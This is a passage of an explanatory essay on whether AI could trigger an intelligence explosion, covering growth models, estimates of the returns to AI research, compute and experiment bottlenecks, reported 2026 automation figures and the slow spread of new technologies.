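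World product avoids this problem because it covers everything people produce, so nobody has to decide which inventions count. But the figures for dates as early as 4500 BC are guesses.

### What happened after 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's simple equation fails from this point because richer people began to have fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas.

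Kremer shows that a more general model can allow for this. He also discusses a change that Charles Jones proposed, in which each new idea may be harder to find than the last:

dA/dt = g × p × A^φ

If φ is below 1, technology (A) can grow at a steady percentage rate only while the population keeps growing. That rate is n / (1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. With φ at 0.5 and population growth of 1 per cent a year, technology grows at 2 per cent a year. If the population stops growing, the rate gradually falls towards zero. Roodman set out to test the usual expectation that world economic growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century.

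American history fits Jones's account only partly. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown about 1.7 per cent a year on average since 1820. Countries can make up for slower population growth for a while by having more of their people do research, and they can also use ideas from abroad.

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, still thinks the long record of growth fits a feedback loop between ideas, output and people reasonably well, though he calls the fit ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes.

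### Workers that people can build

Machines could restore the broken step in Kremer's loop by letting a society turn output into workers again, without waiting for people to have children. A reader of *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people would no longer limit growth.

Suppose each machine worker produces 50,000 dollars of output a year and costs 20,000 to build. If its owner spends two-fifths of the output on new machines, each machine pays for one more every year, so the workforce doubles annually. This is much faster than any human population can grow, but the pace stays the same unless the machines improve. If they also do research that makes machines cheaper or more productive, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Kremer's equation. If each new idea is harder to find, as Jones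 suggests, the workforce has to grow fast enough to make up for it.

In his 2008 article, Hanson gives a similar reason for expecting machine workers to start the next mode. A great improvement in one industry does little for the whole economy, because each industry is a small part of it. But wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap substitutes for human labour would affect nearly everything. His argument assumes machines that can do most mental work about as well as people, but it doesn't depend on their becoming any cleverer.

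His argument therefore supports a fast economy more directly than it supports an intelligence explosion. Farming and industry show that the world economy can change pace dramatically, but nobody knows whether greater intelligence caused either change, and in Kremer's model it caused neither. His argument also makes the past a poor guide to when the next change will come, because that would depend on when people can build machines that replace most human labour, and the growth record doesn't show how hard that is.

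## When machine research speeds up machine research

An economy that can build its own machine workers grows at a steady rate unless the machines also improve, and I. J. Good argued that they would improve themselves. In the paper that named the intelligence explosion, he imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that the argument relies on each machine designing a successor that is better than itself at designing machines.

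"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the gains can shrink towards zero even if every machine improves on its maker. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The first machine researchers build a generation that performs twice as well as they do, but that generation's successor performs only 50% better. If the gains keep halving, to 25% and then 12.5%, performance never reaches five times its starting level. Superintelligence would then be a powerful technology, but the change wouldn't be self-reinforcing, which is one of the tests for a tipping point.

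### An equation for the loop

Economists usually model the loop with a version of Charles Jones's equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^φ

Here A is the quality of the software, or how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. E is the research effort people or machines put into improving it, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. A high φ means better software makes the next improvement easier to find, and a low φ means the easy improvements have already been made.

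As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Suppose instead that machines do all of it on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many machine researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. With a new constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(λ + φ)

and the growth rate of A is

c × A^(λ + φ − 1)

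This rate rises as the software improves only if λ + φ is more than 1. Researchers usually express the same condition through the returns to research:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. The threshold is easiest to explain when λ is 1. At r = 1.2, doubling the total effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, so there are 2.3 times as many machine researchers. The next doubling of total effort requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it sooner. At r = 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

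The same equation gives the time each doubling of A takes. If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, φ is about 0.17, and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take, in total, about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.7 instead, φ is about −0.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an estimate that better software alone has recently doubled the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling under full automation took that long, the two cases would look like this, with r = 1 for comparison:

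| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.8 months | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 4.5 months | 65 months |
| All ten doublings | 28 months | 45 months | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and even at r = 0.7 they happen within 20 years.

Yudkowsky similarly describes a threshold at which each improvement triggers more than one further improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this into a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of machine ability, so AI research could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. AI could also improve very quickly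 without crossing it, which makes a year of rapid progress weak evidence that the loop has started.

### Estimates of r

The most cited estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Whitfill's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and are based on the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

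As an illustration, Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates. The average λ is 1.40 and the average of 1 − φ is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Economists usually assume that λ is no higher than 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, each doubling would take about 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The conclusion is similar, but the dates depend on λ as well as r.

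The historical data also probably make r look too high. AI companies were rapidly increasing their computing power while they improved their software, so researchers can easily credit the software with gains that depended on more computing. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If computing power had stayed fixed, the transformer would have looked like a much smaller advance.

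Other errors could make r look too low. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a smarter machine as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a huge team of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one very good one. The data on effort are also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, so the result depends on how each area is defined.

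Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simpler method. If progress is steady, r is approximately the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, the threshold value. But their measure of effort includes the computing power that companies use for experiments, so the return is lower if machines add only thinking.

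Forethought put the chance that a software loop would accelerate progress at about 50%. This seems a fair reading of the estimates, though their agreement is weaker evidence because a small group wrote most of this research. Parker Whitfill, for example, is an author of both the Epoch AI essay and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Improvements that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad has objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion because improvements get harder to find. History strongly supports this objection. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that computer hardware, farming and drug development have all needed much more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. Machines that took over the research would face the same problem.

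One reply is that r already takes this into account. In the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, φ is close to zero, so a fixed number of researchers would add about the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. Returns would diminish steeply, because once the software was ten times as efficient, that amount would be a tenth as large in percentage terms. The estimates still favour acceleration because there would also be ten times as many machine researchers, and λ is high enough for the extra researchers to more than make up the difference.

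Computer chips show that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled a little more than four times, so r was about 5. Chip research is weak evidence about software, because the measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as thinking. It also couldn't drive such a fast loop, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

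Diminishing returns must eventually slow progress. Every technology has physical limits, and r has to fall below 1 before software reaches them. The important question is how far software can improve before that happens. Forethought says that, on some measures, language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, judging by the computation a human brain has done by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency.

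At r = 1.2, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, machines would close the gap in about three years, and by then progress would be about seven times as fast as at the start. If improvement stopped there, the loop would have produced a large acceleration but nothing close to infinite growth. But nobody has shown that the human brain is the limit, and the comparison is very rough.

### A fixed amount of computing power

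The equation treats thinking as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of its models. Most of the rest went on experiments. If the number of computers stayed the same while machines multiplied the amount of thinking, the machines might soon have far more ideas than they could test.

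Economists often represent this with a formula in which one input can partly replace another:

speed = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of thinking, K is the computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. When ρ is below zero, neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ is −0.2 and thinking is unlimited while K stays at 1, the L term shrinks to zero and the speed is (½)^(−5), or 32 times the starting speed. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 times, even with an endless supply of superintelligent researchers.

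The limit is extremely sensitive to ρ. It is only fourfold at −0.5 but about a thousandfold at −0.1. The same post quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ. So the formula shows that fixed computing power could stop the loop early or hardly matter, but not which is more likely.

A reader of the post pointed out that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed enormously over the history of AI research, yet neither has become the kind of hard limit the formula predicts. The author found this convincing and concluded that ρ was probably closer to zero than −0.2, but thought the point would be weaker if researchers needed experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because they can run few experiments that large.

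Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in large ones, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and machine researchers might get better at this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments.

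A different problem is that some improvements may be of little use without larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a machine's ability is

min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the machine's ability, but raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing. Real software isn't this rigid, but the example shows how a huge advance in algorithms could sit unused until someone built more computers.

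Holding computing power fixed also removes one of the main sources of recent progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progressing at its present rate if the supply of computers stopped growing. In practice, companies will probably keep buying computers, and they can buy more if machine research raises their income, but that feedback loop is slower because it requires building factories and power stations.

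### The work that machines can't do

When machines do only part of the research, the part left to people limits how fast research can go. If machines did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it would go a hundred times as fast. The last few per cent of automation can therefore speed up research more than all the automation before it.

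Cunningham and colleagues describe how partial automation could also produce a spurt that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost 50 million dollars each, and machines can improve only one. If they make that process a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from 100 million dollars to 50.5 million. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on the same process will achieve almost nothing. Some processes also have a low ceiling. A program that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

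They expect machines to help most where results are easy to check. A machine can test in minutes whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new kind of neural network is better can take a large experiment. Machines could therefore become extremely good at improving certain software without becoming much better at most other work. Premise 4 is about changes in civilisation, so acceleration confined to AI software would satisfy only part of it.

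People could still automate the difficult tasks before they became a serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled this in 2026 and found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle start an explosion despite such bottlenecks. The model also allows separate loops to add together, so a software loop too weak to sustain itself might be strong enough with help from better chips and the money that AI earns. But researchers have no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

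### How long each round takes

The equation also assumes that the software improves continuously, but AI companies train and release their models one after another. Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap. The noise therefore rises in steps too short to notice, whereas a round of AI research can take months or years.

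He calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity. If rounds have a fixed length, only a finite number fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. For example, if every round took three months and made the software ten times as efficient, its efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year but never become infinite. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero.

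The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose machines take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real machines would reach a minimum time per doubling long before that. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, though companies can shorten the wait by improving a model after its main training instead of starting again.

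Ord finds it plausible that each round would improve the software by a fixed proportion and that there is a limit to how short the rounds could get. In that case, growth might speed up as machines took over from people, then hold steady at a much higher rate, and finally slow as the software approached some limit. Growth would never become infinite, but the steady rate could still be far beyond anything people have experienced.

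The choice of scale matters here too, as it did for the chess program's score. When a machine stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. So a curve that heads towards infinity on one measure of ability may mean only that machines have mastered a certain kind of task.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Until recently, most of this was theory, because machines did little AI research. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 that includes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect figures that the companies have published. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in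 August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure, so the figure needs an outside check. Even if it is right, it measures how much of the work machines do, not how much faster the work gets done. If machines did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be bigger if AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, or smaller if machines mostly do extra work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

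OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. A company is unlikely to give up so much computing power without some benefit, but the figure doesn't measure what OpenAI gained. The share may also still be small, since a 100-fold rise could start from almost nothing.

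Measures of productivity have risen too, but most depend on what people say about their own work. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times in a survey for the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates are hard to trust, because in a 2025 METR experiment experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Anthropic also counts eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day as in 2024, but the number of lines doesn't measure the quality of the code.

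Some evidence bears directly on the quality of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues showed that AI can perform very differently at engineering and at open-ended research.

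These results fit partial automation better than a loop that runs without people. They also show that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, has recently doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. A research project also involves more than a single long task with a clear goal.

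### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how close AI research is to the threshold. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if companies stopped adding people and computers. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

The return to research is about 1, as in their estimate of r. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Past models suggest a value of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on ability, so doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points must double the research effort, so each point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

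The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If AI has since made engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase in productivity.

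This is a reasonable first estimate, but it combines Opus 4.8's score with a survey about Mythos Preview, and it treats people's productivity at their own tasks as the productivity of research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would put AI further from the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect has been growing. A point of extra ability probably matters more when machines can do whole projects than when they can only finish a line of code. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably getting closer to it.

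Some critics doubt that this trend will lead to a self-sustaining loop. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that machines can improve parts of the process. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. But he argues that people still set the goals and the framework, and that improving parts of a process is very different from creating one that sustains itself. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but can't get them to keep one another going.

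Klainerman also asks what measurable objective could have led a machine to calculus or the theory of evolution. If the loop needs ideas of that kind, success at coding is weak evidence that machines can complete it. But much of the progress in AI has come from people combining many modest improvements, and machines are already good at finding some of those. His comparison with the cell is also imperfect, because people can fill whatever gaps machines leave in AI research and automate them one at a time, whereas a cell with a missing part usually doesn't work at all.

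Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is sceptical for a different reason. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he expects AI to become reliable at many tasks it now rarely gets right, but not intelligent enough to transform a whole field. He thinks software engineers will have much better tools but largely the same constraints. AI would then improve across many skills at once, without runaway improvement in the narrow set of skills that the loop depends on.

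Forecasters have also been cautious. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple in pace by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, was more confident. In May 2026 he gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI system could build its successor unaided even if each improvement were harder to make than the last.

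### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research could become much faster even if r is below 1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. But AI companies have been increasing the computing power available for running their models about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. If those trends continued, the number of machine researchers the companies could run would grow 25-fold a year.

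They describe this as roughly 600 times faster than the growth of human effort, comparing 2,400 per cent with 4 per cent. Measured by doubling time, it is about 80 times faster, since machine effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years. At first this makes little difference to total research effort, because the machines contribute so little. Once they contribute as much as all human researchers, the total grows at nearly the machines' rate.

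MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress at the current rate into ten years. If research had no diminishing returns, about ten times the present effort would be enough. They estimate that effort would instead have to grow 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year, because improvements get harder to find and researchers duplicate work.

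| Over the ten years after machines match human research effort | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | no growth | doubles each year |
| Software loop | no | yes |
| Growth in AI research effort each year | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Total growth in AI research effort | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

Both cases far exceed the 600-fold requirement. By their model, the conservative case would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade. So civilisation could speed up enormously without an intelligence explosion, as long as machines can do the research and companies can run more of them each year. This would support the first claim in premise 4, that more intelligence brings faster change, but not the second, that the change feeds on itself.

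The conservative case may be less conservative than it looks. It assumes that companies stop increasing the computing power they use for training, but that their algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient every year for ten years. If many past improvements in software depended on ever larger training runs, as the evidence on the transformer suggests, progress in algorithms would probably slow down too. But even if machine effort only doubled each year after reaching the human level, it would grow about a thousandfold in the decade and still meet the requirement.

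The more important assumption is that machines can replace human researchers in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is fairly likely within ten or twenty years. Much research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, so they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. That is still far below the 10 million-fold increase in the conservative case. But extra thinking can make up for slow experiments only if better planning, simulation or existing data can replace them.

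## What limits the speed of change outside the computer

If Bostrom is right that civilisation mainly lacks brain power, machines that could do nearly all mental work would end the shortage. But somebody would still have to grow the cells, pour the concrete and retrain the nurses, and that work may then set the pace of change. A step that nobody can speed up as much as the others is called a bottleneck, or a weak link.

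### When every task has to be done

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. Total output is

Y = A × (average of X^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

X is how much of each task gets done, and A is the general level of technology. As in the formula for thinking and computing power in AI research, the further ρ is below zero, the less an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

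The arithmetic is easiest when ρ is −1, because output is then one divided by the average of 1/X. Suppose half the tasks become infinitely fast and the rest stay as they were. For the fast half, 1/X falls to zero, so the average halves and output only doubles. If 95 per cent of tasks become infinitely fast, the average falls to a twentieth and output rises twentyfold. Similarly, if a doctor spends half her day writing notes and a machine takes them over, she can see twice as many patients, however fast the machine writes.

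Other values of ρ give very different results. The table shows total output as a multiple of what it was before.

| Tasks that become infinitely fast | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 7.2 |

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the value in the last column. It also cites an estimate by Young for capital and labour that would put ρ between −1.5 and −1. Nobody has measured ρ well for tasks across a whole economy.

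Jones and Tonetti use their value to calculate how much output would rise if machines did some of today's work infinitely well. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, and an unlimited supply of it would add less than 1 per cent to output. Mental work that people could do remotely at a computer earns about a third of national income, and an unlimited supply of it would add about 19 per cent to output.

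The 19 per cent figure does not include anything the displaced workers might do next. Suppose they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. If other labour and capital each earn a third of income, the labour available for those jobs would double, and the same formula gives a rise of about 48 per cent. Neither figure includes the effect of new inventions, though an unlimited supply of good engineers would surely find some ways to improve farming or building.

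Aghion and Jones's chapter separates mental tasks from physical ones. If a superintelligence can keep raising productivity at physical tasks without limit, output explodes along with intelligence. If natural laws limit physical productivity, output does not explode, and growth may even become slow. So we can't use the formula to predict how fast the world would change without an estimate of how much thinking can improve physical work.

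### A hundred million times more computing

Computers are the best historical evidence for weak links. Aghion and colleagues point out that the fastest machines do arithmetic about 100 billion times as fast as those of the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

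US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by Jones, notes that electric lighting, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, in which case AI could be the next invention that keeps it at 2 per cent.

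Automation can also continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated goods become so cheap that they make up only about a third of the economy, and people keep earning the other two-thirds from fewer and fewer tasks.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would have been lost. On this estimate, most of the growth came from giving machines more kinds of work, and improving machines at the tasks they already did would have contributed little. But the estimate depends on a shaky measurement, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their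 minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

This history is weaker evidence for slow growth than it seems. Computers took over calculation and left the rest of the work to people. Human-level machines would, by definition, also take over deciding what to calculate, so they would remove some of the bottlenecks that held computers back, though not the physical ones.

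### Experiments that take their own time

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments, which can go no faster than the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider.

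Simulation can replace only some of this work. Kelly points out that a model runs faster than the real thing because it leaves something out, so researchers have to check it against reality to see whether they left out something important. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

Parts of Kelly's essay are out of date. In 2017 he found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, but the length of task it can complete has since doubled every few months. His point about experiments, however, doesn't depend on how clever the machines are. He also accepts that AI will speed up discovery a great deal, and objects only to the idea that it will do so instantly.

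In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines millions of machines that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He thinks they wouldn't transform the world in seconds or days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he finds it equally implausible that they would add very little. He proposes asking how much one more unit of intelligence would help, just as economists ask how much one more pilot helps an air force that is short of planes.

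Amodei's list of things that can hold intelligence back includes the speed of cells and machinery, missing data, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Some systems are also chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Amodei expects machines to find ways around many of these limits in time. For example, they might develop tests on cells to replace slower tests on animals.

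He guesses that machines would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. By his estimate, more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

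CRISPR only partly supports Amodei's argument. Biologists spent much of the delay on experiments to find out what the system did in bacteria, though in hindsight the delay looks like a failure of insight. A cleverer researcher might have needed fewer experiments, but would still have needed some.

Amodei's estimate also depends on doing many things at once. Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years, with two years of thinking and ten of experiments and trials. Instant thinking would shorten that only to ten. But if machines found a hundred promising treatments at the start, and there were enough laboratories and patients, researchers could test them all in the same ten years. Experiments that each depend on the result of the last have to be done in order. If each takes a year, only five can be done in five years, whoever designs them. This is why Amodei thinks a century of progress in one year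 is very unlikely.

Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs have small effects, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Much better drugs would therefore get through trials faster. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for Covid in about nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in two months. A drug against ageing might still take decades to test unless someone finds an early sign that it works.

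Amodei has a commercial interest in high expectations, and he calls his predictions guesses. But he gives a reason for each limit and for how far machines could get around it, so his estimate of a roughly tenfold speedup is easier to assess than a claim that change would be instant or negligible. The estimate applies only to fields where the results come from a laboratory, so it doesn't cover projects like building a power station, which take more than a discovery.

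### Concrete, energy and permission

Some technologies, such as power stations, have little room left to improve. The best gas-fired stations already turn a little over 60 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity. No design could reach 100 per cent, so a superintelligence could not double their efficiency. It could build more stations or choose a different source of energy, but somebody would have to supply the land, steel and turbines.

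The AI industry has already met such limits. By late 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, the chipmaker TSMC had raised its revenue by 50 per cent since 2022 but its investment by only 10 per cent, and generators and cooling equipment threatened to hold up new data centres. Sequoia is an investor, and spending plans change quickly, so this account should be read with some caution. TSMC's limit was partly a decision. The company was asking its customers' customers about demand, as a sensible firm would before building a plant that takes years to pay for itself. Machines might design such a plant much faster without making anyone more willing to finance it.

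Laws and public opinion can hold a technology back for much longer than engineering does. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Governments can also relax rules suddenly, as several did during the pandemic, so this limit is the hardest to forecast. AI could help write better rules, but a government that distrusts AI is unlikely to use it for that.

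### How quickly firms change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most influential case that all this will take decades. In their essay on AI as a "normal" technology, they compare AI with electricity. They say that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact" (Berkman Klein Center, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025), but they expect that impact to come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts, *Lab vs. Life*).

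In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates a new method from the products that use it, and the products from their spread through the economy. He finds a speed limit at every stage. A model can score well in a test long before it is reliable enough for a bank or a hospital. Even when a reliable product exists, firms have to reorganise before they gain much from it.

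Slow adoption also slows invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work. But people won't give it important work until it is reliable, and it needs that work to become reliable. Self-driving cars took decades because developers needed experience on real roads but couldn't put many cars there until the cars were safe.

Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity too. Their owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, including the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of American factories' mechanical power in about 1900 and took roughly two more decades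 to reach half. Jones says that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years.

Early figures for AI fit this pattern. Narayanan reports that about 40 per cent of US adults use generative AI, which produces text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which is what one would get if AI saved people a quarter of their time whenever they used it.

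The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, more than half of firms would use AI within five years, a much faster spread than that of the electric motor. However, a firm counts as a user even if one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot, so the figure measures how many firms have started using AI and is little evidence of how many have reorganised.

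Programmers adopted AI early, and their results are a good test of the bottleneck argument. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

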